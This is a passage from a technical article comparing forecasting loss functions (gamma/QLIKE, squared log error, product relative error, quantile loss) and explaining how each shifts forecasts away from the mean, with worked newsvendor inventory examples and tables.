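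Like expected squared error, the expected gamma loss of a forecast f is the sum of an unavoidable part and the gamma loss of f measured against the mean. In the running example, the unavoidable part is 0.144, a forecast of 60 adds 0.156, and a forecast of 125 adds 0.023.

The gamma loss shows that comparing the penalties for two equal misses is not quite enough to predict the fitted forecast. At a forecast of 100, the gamma loss is 0.193 if demand is 50 and 0.095 if demand is 150, so the penalty for overforecasting is about twice as large. The fit still stays at the mean because it depends on how each penalty changes as the forecast moves. Raising the forecast by one unit adds about 0.005 to the first penalty and subtracts about 0.005 from the second. Under squared percentage error, the first change is about nine times the second, so the fitted forecast falls below the mean.

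Researchers can't observe an asset's volatility on a given day, so they use a stand-in, such as the day's squared return, that is right on average but very noisy. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, worked out which losses rank forecasts the same way with the stand-in as they would with the true value. Squared error and the gamma loss, which finance researchers call QLIKE, both pass this test, but squared percentage error fails it. If the true value is 100 and the stand-in is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecast of 60 gives the lowest average squared percentage error, while a forecast of 100 gives the lowest average for the other two losses. Among the losses that pass, the gamma loss is the only one, up to a constant multiple, that depends solely on the ratio of the stand-in to the forecast.

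Under mild conditions, a loss whose target is the mean must have a slope of the form (f − y) × h(f), where f is the forecast, y is the actual and h is some positive function. If we multiply both f and y by 10, a loss that depends only on their ratio stays the same, so its slope, which is loss per unit of forecast, must fall to a tenth. But f − y has grown tenfold, so h must fall to a hundredth. The same must hold for every multiple, which is only possible if h(f) = constant/f². Integrating the slope then gives the gamma loss.

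The name comes from the gamma distribution. Smart (2017), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, points out that reweighting gives maximum likelihood estimates when the noise has that distribution but doesn't depend on it, which is the property Tofallis wanted for percentage least squares. The loss also handles zeros better than percentage errors do. The term ln y has no effect on the fit, so it can be dropped, and y/f + ln f can be minimised even when some actuals are zero. The forecasts must stay positive, however, and a straight line may fall to zero or below. When the actual is above zero, the loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, so forecasting next to nothing, which works so well against percentage errors, fails badly here.

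The gamma loss gives the same fit as reweighting, so it has the same weakness. It assumes that noise grows in proportion to size. If noise is the same number of units everywhere, the fit gives small cases too much weight and has more random error than least squares. If the model has the wrong shape, the fit can be far off on the total, as it is for the 18 industries.

### Squared error of logarithms

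Many analysts take logarithms before fitting. The loss is (ln f − ln y)², the square of the logarithm of f/y, and it treats a forecast of twice the actual exactly like a forecast of half the actual. Since it is a squared error on the log scale, its target there is the average logarithm. Converting back gives

f = exp(E[ln Y]),

the *geometric mean*, which for two equally likely values is the square root of their product. In the running example it is √(50 × 150) = 86.6. For a lognormal outcome it equals the median.

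In 2015 Tofallis recommended this loss, under the name log accuracy ratio, as a replacement for MAPE in choosing and fitting models. He proved that a least squares fit to it predicts the geometric mean, which people recognise, unlike the statistic a MAPE fit predicts. He presents the measure as free of MAPE's bias towards low forecasts. This is true relative to the geometric mean, but a log fit is still below the mean by about ½c², a quarter of the shortfall from squared percentage error. Smart and Roye explain in *Nonlinear Regression Comparisons* that this is a problem for cost analysts because they usually add estimates together to make a budget, and medians don't add up to the right total.

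The usual repair is to multiply by exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the errors on the log scale. This is exactly the ratio of mean to median for a lognormal outcome. For other outcomes it is an approximation, and its quality varies:

| Outcome | Mean | Geometric mean | After multiplying by exp(σ²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, standard deviation 50 | 100 | 89.4 | 100 |
| Gamma, standard deviation 50 | 100 | 87.8 | 101.2 |
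| 50 or 150, equally likely | 100 | 86.6 | 100.7 |
| 50 or 150, with a 1% chance of 1 | 99 | 82.8 | 106.1 |
| Exponential waiting time | 100 | 56.1 | 127.8 |

The correction works well for moderate noise even when the assumed distribution is wrong, but it overshoots when some outcomes fall close to zero. An outcome near zero has a very large negative logarithm, which lowers the geometric mean and increases σ².

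Smart tested the lognormal assumption on 32 formulas from a NASA and Air Force cost model, and a standard test did not reject it at the 5% level for 31 of them. This is weak evidence that the errors are lognormal, since each formula had between 17 and 121 data points. The gamma distribution also fitted well in an example he plots. The table suggests that whether the errors are lognormal or gamma doesn't matter much for ordinary noise like this.

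In small samples, estimates of σ² are uncertain. Smart gives an adjusted correction, the "Ping factor", exp((1 − p/n)s²/2), where n is the number of observations, p the number of coefficients and s² the estimated variance. For the eight batches of missiles it raises the estimates by 0.8%, compared with 1.1% for the plain correction. Goldberg and Touw mention a simpler factor, 1 + σ²/2, that does not assume a lognormal outcome and gives 99.7 in the running example. An analyst can also multiply the forecast by the average of y/f over the past data, which returns the mean exactly when the forecast is constant.

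Book (2012), in *Significant Reasons to Eschew Log-Log OLS Regression when Deriving Estimating Relationships*, adds that log fits are usually low but sometimes high, and that the analyst has to recalculate the standard error after correcting the bias. The paper also objects that regressing the logarithm of cost on the logarithm of weight forces fixed costs to be zero, because the resulting curve passes through the origin. This last objection applies to log-log regression, not to squared log error itself. Smart shows that a spreadsheet solver can minimise squared log error for any formula, including one with a fixed cost.

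Tofallis points out that regressing ln y, though commonly believed to be the same as minimising squared percentage error, only approximates it, and only when all the errors are small. Even then, the two fits differ slightly in bias, by an amount of the same order as the terms the approximation drops.

### Losses that use both percentages

If one divisor pulls the forecast down and the other pushes it up, a loss could use both. Chen and colleagues' method, *least product relative error*, multiplies the two relative errors together:

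(f − y)²/(f × y) = f/y + y/f − 2.

The expected loss is f × E[1/Y] + E[Y]/f − 2. Setting its slope to zero gives f² = E[Y]/E[1/Y], so the best forecast is the square root of the product of the mean and the harmonic mean. In the running example it is √(100 × 75) = 86.6, the same as for logarithms. This is below the mean because dividing by the actual lowers the forecast about twice as much as dividing by the forecast raises it.

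*Robust relative error estimation* (Hirose and Masuda, 2018) reviews a family of such losses, some of which add the two relative errors or take the larger one. Like the log loss, they all give the same penalty for forecasting twice the actual as for forecasting half of it. That is why, in the example with two equally likely outcomes, they all give the same answer as the log loss, 86.6, which is too high by the same factor in one case as it is too low in the other. With other outcomes the answers differ slightly. For the roll of a die, the product loss gives 2.93 and the log loss 2.99, while the mean is 3.5.

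Of the losses Hirose and Masuda compare, only the product loss has a matching noise distribution, a smooth curve and a single minimum that a computer can find reliably. It still contains 1/y, so outcomes near zero strongly influence the forecast. A 1% chance that demand is 1 lowers the best forecast from 86.6 to 65.3, a much smaller drop than the one from 60 to 2.3 under squared percentage error. Hirose and Masuda also found the product loss less robust to outliers in their experiments than earlier work had suggested. They propose giving less weight to outcomes that the fitted distribution makes very unlikely, such as a factory's electricity use on a holiday or an exceptionally hot day.

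*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* proposes a different compromise between errors in original units and percentage errors, the family |f − y|ᵖ × y^q with −p < q < 0. With p = 2, the loss is squared error weighted by y^q, so the target is a reweighted mean, E[Y^(1+q)]/E[Y^q]. For modest noise, this target is below the mean by a fraction of about |q| × c².

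| q | Loss | Best forecast for 50 or 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | squared error | 100 |
| −0.5 | squared error ÷ √actual | 86.6 |
| −1 | squared error ÷ actual | 75 |
| −2 | squared percentage error | 60 |

The paper suggests choosing p and q by asking a decision-maker how acceptable various errors would be on various actual values, then fitting the answers by regression. But each question fixes the actual value, so none of them asks whether forecasts should be low. Someone can sensibly say that an error of 500 is worse on a population of 1,000 than on a million, and that answer commits them to low forecasts. A loss that divides by the size the forecaster expected, as reweighting does, would reflect the same view about scale and still aim for the mean.

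### Rescaling after a percentage fit

A forecaster with a model fitted to squared percentage error can keep it and multiply all its forecasts by one number, so that they add up to the actual total. The ice cream shop's forecasts from such a model add up to 360, but actual sales were 600. Multiplying the forecasts by 600/360 turns 60 and 120 into 100 and 200, the average sales at each temperature.

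This fully corrects the bias if the noise is multiplicative with the same c everywhere and the model has the right shape. Every forecast is then off by the same factor, and the rescaled curve converges to the mean. Cost analysts use a similar correction, a "balance-adjustment factor" that makes the average residual zero, according to the conference talk *Generalized Degrees of Freedom*.

Multiplying every forecast by the same factor can't correct a bias that differs between products. For example, suppose two products each have mean demand of 100, but the first sells 90 or 110 and the second sells 50 or 150. The forecasts that minimize squared percentage error are 98 and 60, which add up to 158 instead of 200. Rescaling them to the right total gives 124 and 76. The steady product's forecast goes from 2% too low to 24% too high, and the erratic product's is still 24% too low. A company that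 rescales across its whole range moves stock from its erratic products to its steady ones. Separate factors for each product or group would fix this, provided each has enough history to estimate its factor.

Rescaling also leaves errors in a fitted line. In Li and colleagues' simulated demand, the line fitted to squared percentage error in the noisiest case is too low by about 70 at the lowest price and 120 at the highest. After rescaling, it is about 50 too high at the lowest price and 50 too low at the highest, so it still exaggerates how much a higher price reduces sales.

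For the 18 industries the factor is 1.414. The rescaled line is

Sales = 12,471 + 25.29 × R&D,

and it does reasonably well:

| Line | Total forecast (actual 1,615,955) | MAPE | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1,616,307 | 105% | 42,500 |
| Percentage least squares | 1,142,524 | 38.5% | 40,200 |
| Percentage least squares, rescaled | 1,615,955 | 45.6% | 42,200 |

The rescaled fit has the right total and less than half the MAPE of least squares. But the smallest industry had 57% of the weight in choosing the slope and intercept, and rescaling doesn't change that. Rescaling also raises the forecast for the biggest research spender from 40% too high to 98% too high.

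### What the software offers and where each loss aims

In 2003 Goldberg and Touw wrote that reweighting was becoming available in statistical packages, and it is now standard. R's glm function fits a gamma regression by this kind of repeated weighting, and the Python library scikit-learn also offers gamma regression. The popular tree-based programs XGBoost and LightGBM both offer a gamma loss. LightGBM and the neural network library Keras offer MAPE as a fitting loss, but neither corrects the forecasts towards the mean. XGBoost and Keras offer squared log error, in a version that adds 1 to the forecast and the actual so that it can handle zeros. Any program that accepts weights can fit to squared percentage error. Defaults are worth checking too, since Hyndman's forecast package for R, which can take logarithms before fitting, returns the median unless the user asks for the adjustment that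 gives the mean.

Most of these squared relative losses are nearly identical for small errors. If t is ln(f/y), which is about 0.01 for a forecast 1% too high, then squared percentage error is t² + t³ + …, squared error divided by the squared forecast is t² − t³ + …, squared log error is t², and twice the gamma loss is t² − t³/3 + …. They differ in k, the coefficient of t³, which increases the penalty for overforecasts when positive and for underforecasts when negative. For modest noise, the best forecast is about mean × (1 − ½c² − 1.5kc²). This gives the 2c² shortfall when k = 1, the c² excess when k = −1, and the mean when k = −1/3, because the two c² terms cancel.

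The last column of the table uses a lognormal outcome with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50.

| Loss or method | Target | 50 or 150, equally likely | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 100 | 100 |
| Absolute error | median | 50 to 150 | 89.4 |
| Absolute percentage error | median after weighting by 1/y | 50 | 71.6 |
| Squared percentage error | E[1/Y]/E[1/Y²] | 60 | 64.0 |
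| Squared error ÷ actual | harmonic mean | 75 | 80 |
| Absolute error ÷ forecast | median after weighting by y | 150 | 111.8 |
| Squared error ÷ squared forecast | E[Y²]/E[Y] | 125 | 125 |
| Squared error ÷ squared previous forecast, repeated | mean | 100 | 100 |
| Gamma loss | mean | 100 | 100 |
| Squared log error | geometric mean | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Squared log error, then × exp(σ²/2) | mean, if lognormal | 100.7 | 100 |
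| Least product relative error | √(mean × harmonic mean) | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Squared percentage error, then rescaled | mean, if c is the same everywhere | 100 | 100 |

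## When a low forecast is what the user wants

Li and colleagues know that fitting to squared percentage error makes forecasts too low, and they present this as an advantage for some businesses, such as those selling fruit, vegetables, fresh meat, milk and fashion. A shop that orders too much milk pays to store it and throws away what expires, while a shop that orders too little only misses some sales. If unsold milk costs much more than a missed sale, a forecast that is 20 units too low does less harm than one that is 20 units too high. The shoe retailer in their study seems to fit this pattern, since it rarely sold out within the eleven weeks and usually had leftover shoes to mark down.

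Ordering less than average demand can raise profits. How much less depends on the costs of ordering too much and too little, and operations researchers have a standard way to calculate it.

### One order, placed before demand is known

In the *newsvendor problem*, a newspaper seller decides in the morning how many papers to buy, and any left in the evening are worthless. *Subscription-Based Inventory Planning for E-Grocery Retailing* (2024) describes this as a suitable model for groceries with a very short shelf life, such as fruit, vegetables and meat.

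Let s be the *shortage cost*, the profit lost on each unit that customers wanted and could not buy, and h the *holding cost*, the loss on each unsold unit. Suppose the seller has ordered Q units and considers one more. The extra unit loses h if demand is Q or less and earns s if demand is higher. Ordering more therefore pays until

h × P(demand ≤ Q) = s × P(demand > Q), which means P(demand ≤ Q) = s/(s + h).

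The best order is a *quantile* of demand, the level that demand stays at or below with a given probability. If s/(s + h) is 0.4, the best order is the 40% quantile, which covers all demand on 40% of days.

Suppose a shop buys bouquets for $6, sells them for $10 and throws away any left unsold. The shortage cost is $4 and the holding cost is $6, so the best order is the 40% quantile of demand. If demand is lognormal with mean 100 and standard deviation 50, that is 79 bouquets. The forecast that minimises expected squared percentage error is 64. The table gives the expected daily profit from different orders at three purchase prices.

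| Purchase price | Best quantile | Best order | Profit from the best order | Profit from ordering 100 | Profit from ordering 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 70% | 115 | $521 | $513 | $414 |
| $6 | 40% | 79 | $234 | $213 | $222 |
| $9 | 10% | 49 | $40 | −$87 | $30 |

Li and colleagues are right about the $6 and $9 bouquets, because ordering 64 earns more than ordering the mean. For this demand, that is true whenever the purchase price is above about $5.80. With the $3 bouquet, ordering 64 earns the shop about $100 a day less than ordering the mean. The mean isn't the best order for any of the three, and *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) makes the same objection to ordering the average forecast.

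Perishability alone doesn't determine whether a low forecast is best, either. If the shop could sell yesterday's $6 bouquets for $4, the holding cost would fall from $6 to $2. The best quantile would then be 67%, and the best order 110 bouquets. The shoe retailer's markdowns recover some of its costs in the same way.

### The noise sets the discount

The percentage forecast is 64 in every row of the table because its formula doesn't include costs. If demand is lognormal, demand is at or below this forecast with probability Φ(−1.5σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below x. The forecast is therefore a quantile of demand, and each quantile is the best order for one ratio of holding cost to shortage cost.

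| Noise (σ) | Forecast as a share of the mean | Quantile of demand | Right if holding cost ÷ shortage cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 38% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 14 |

Suppose the shop sells two kinds of bouquet, both bought for $6 and sold for $10, with mean demand of 100 each. One has σ = 0.1 and the other σ = 1. The best orders are 97 and 47, but minimizing squared percentage error gives forecasts of 98 and 14. At these prices, the forecast equals the best order only if σ is about 0.17.

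The chance of selling out should depend only on the costs. But if a company orders the amount forecast by a model fitted to squared percentage error, that chance also falls as the model improves. Better predictors reduce σ, which moves both the forecast and the best order closer to the mean, but only the best order keeps the chance of selling out the same.

The shoe data allow a test that doesn't assume a lognormal distribution. If 64% of forecasts are too low, the typical forecast is at about the 36% quantile of demand, which suits a product whose holding cost is about 1.8 (64/36) times its shortage cost. For the three classes of shoe, the shares of low forecasts on the training data imply ratios of about 1.1, 1.8 and 1.6. Li and colleagues recommend the method for products whose holding cost is "much greater" than their shortage cost, but none of these ratios is large. They don't give the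 retailer's costs, so the right ratio is unknown.

In fashion, a shortage can also cost more than overproduction. Hongmin Li's slides on *Reducing the Cost of Demand Uncertainty through Accurate Response to Early Sales*, a 1996 paper by Fisher and Raman, describe the skiwear company Sport Obermeyer. Its shortage cost was the wholesale price minus the variable cost, and its overproduction cost was the variable cost minus whatever the leftover clothes fetched. The shortage cost was generally three to four times the overproduction cost, so the best order quantity is between the 75% and 80% quantiles of demand. With the demand in the bouquet example, that is 123 to 133 units, about twice the percentage forecast.

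Low orders aren't always best for fresh food either. *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (2022) simulates a retailer whose stock can spoil. When the retailer planned with the full distribution of demand, it ordered about 104 units per period on average, met 98.5% of demand and let 3.4 units spoil.

Low orders can also distort the data for later forecasts. When a product sells out, the records show how many units the shop had, not how many customers wanted. Li and colleagues leave out cases where a product sold out, which made little difference in their data because there were few. Suppose weekly demand is 50 or 150 and the shop orders 60. It sells out whenever demand is 150. If it drops those weeks, every remaining week shows sales of 50, so the next forecast is 50. If it counts them as sales of 60, the next forecast is 54. Ordering the mean causes the same kind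 of error, but a company that orders low on purpose sells out more often. According to Müller, Huber and colleagues, traditional methods for ordering several products at once correct sales records for this as part of their first step.

### Fitting the quantile directly

A forecaster who knows the two costs can fit a model to the quantile they require. The *quantile loss*, also called the *pinball loss*, for a quantile q is

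- q × (y − f) if the actual is above the forecast
- (1 − q) × (f − y) if the forecast is above the actual.

Raising the forecast f by one unit adds 1 − q to the loss when demand is at or below f and subtracts q when it is above. These changes cancel on average when demand is at or below f with probability q. With q = 0.4, an overforecast of 10 gives a loss of 6 and an underforecast of 10 gives a loss of 4, which are the bouquet shop's losses divided by 10. The quantile loss with q = s/(s + h) is the newsvendor's cost divided by s + h, so minimising one minimises the other. At q = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, and forecasting the median minimises it.

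Without predictors, the fit requires only sorting. *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* (2016) describes a method by Bertsimas and Thiele that sorts past demand from lowest to highest and takes the value a fraction q of the way up the list. With ten past days and q = 0.4, the shop orders the fourth-lowest demand. With predictors, the fit can use almost the same linear program as for absolute percentage error, with weights of q and 1 − q in place of 1/y.

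Quantile forecasts are also easy to check. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) recommends comparing q with the share of actuals that fall below the forecast. A forecast of the 40% quantile should be above demand on about 40% of days. If it is above demand on only 25%, the shop is ordering too little.

Li and colleagues write down the newsvendor's cost but don't fit to it, because it has a sharp corner where the forecast equals the actual. Squared percentage error is smooth, which makes it convenient for the gradient method they use to search for coefficients. The corner is not a serious obstacle, though, since researchers now routinely train neural networks on the quantile loss, which has the same kind of corner. A more lasting difficulty is that extreme quantiles take a lot of data to estimate. An estimate of the 7% quantile from 100 past days depends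 mainly on the few days with the lowest values.

In *A data-driven newsvendor problem*, Huber, Müller and colleagues (2019) compared several approaches on sales data from a large German bakery chain. Machine learning clearly beat traditional methods when there was enough data, and better forecasting helped more than any other use of the data. A shop with a good forecasting model may therefore not need to replace it.

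The shop can keep the model and adjust its forecasts afterwards. It divides each past actual by its forecast and multiplies new forecasts by the required quantile of these ratios. This works even for a model fitted to squared percentage error, provided the ratios are spread the same way for large and small forecasts. The shop then decides for itself how far to lower the forecasts, and people who need a forecast for other purposes can use a different multiplier.

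If users don't know that a forecast is already discounted, they may discount it again. Suppose the bouquet shop's planner mistakes the forecast of 64 for mean demand and lowers it to the 40% quantile that a mean of 64 would imply. The shop then orders 51, when the best order is 79.

### Adding store forecasts into a buying total

Li and colleagues add up store forecasts to get the chain's buying total. Suppose a chain has 25 stores with independent lognormal demand, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 50. Total demand has a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 50 × √25 = 250. That is 10% of the mean, compared with 50% for a single store, because high sales in some stores offset low sales in others. Fitting to squared percentage error gives a forecast of 64 per store, or 1,600 for the chain, which is 36% too low. For one store, the shortfall of 36 is less than one standard deviation.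 For the chain, the shortfall of 900 is 3.6 standard deviations, so total demand will almost never be as low as the forecast.

The sum of the store forecasts can be too low for the chain even when each forecast is right for its store. If the holding cost is 3.2 times the shortage cost, 64 is the best order for each store. If every store must order for itself and can't return or exchange stock, the chain should buy 1,600. But if the chain can keep some stock in a warehouse and send it where it sells, it should buy about 2,320, the 24% quantile of total demand. Li and colleagues say that the store forecasts can also guide the *initial* shipment to each store, which suggests that their retailer is closer to the second case.

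How much the random errors cancel depends on how similar the stores are. An unpopular design may sell badly everywhere, making the total nearly as uncertain as the sales of a single store. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) illustrates this with two products, each with gamma demand of shape 2 and mean 2. The table gives its results for two unrelated products, plus a last row calculated from the gamma formula for squared percentage error.

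| Forecast that minimises | Each product | Sum of the two forecasts | Best forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| Absolute percentage error | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 |
| Squared percentage error | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best forecast of the total under absolute percentage error falls to 1.67 when the two products tend to sell well together, and rises to 3.56 when one tends to sell well while the other sells badly. Under squared error it is 4 in every case, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The commentary concludes that it makes no sense to demand forecasts that both add up and minimise MAPE. Quantiles don't add up either, so a chain that wants a particular quantile of total demand should forecast the mean for each store, add up the means, and then choose the quantile for the total.

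### Users who care about relative error itself

Some users have no order to place and want forecasts that are close in percentage terms. Park and Stefanski wrote that engineers often think this way. The environmental engineers who prompted their work gave "engineering and political reasons" for wanting fewer large percentage errors, and they also wanted a simple, widely applicable method.

Fitting to squared percentage error gives these users much of what they want. With lognormal demand of mean 100 and standard deviation 50, a forecast of 100 is more than twice the actual about 11% of the time. Lowering the forecast to 64, which minimizes expected squared percentage error, cuts this to about 1.5%. The chance of missing by more than 50% of the actual falls much less, from 31% to 28%. For a user whose loss is the squared percentage error, 64 is the correct forecast, and it is biased only in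 the sense that it differs from the mean.

Percentage least squares is also simple, because a formula gives its single solution. Jones and colleagues extend it to curves of any shape. To predict an outcome, their method fits a short straight line by squared percentage error, giving the most weight to past cases with similar predictors. They used it on two sets of software modules, one of 27 and one of 40, to predict how many changes programmers would make to each module from a measure of its complexity. They judged the curves much better than straight lines that earlier researchers had fitted using absolute relative errors.

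Users who care about relative error still have to choose what to divide the error by. Tofallis suggests dividing by the prediction when a scientific theory gives the form of the model and the errors come from measurement, and by the actual value when the true model is unknown, as in finance or psychology. For an engineer who considers a forecast of half the true value as bad as a forecast of twice the true value, squared log error is a better fit, because squared percentage error is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second. This difference matters when forecasting floods or pollutants, where forecasting too low may be the dangerous error.
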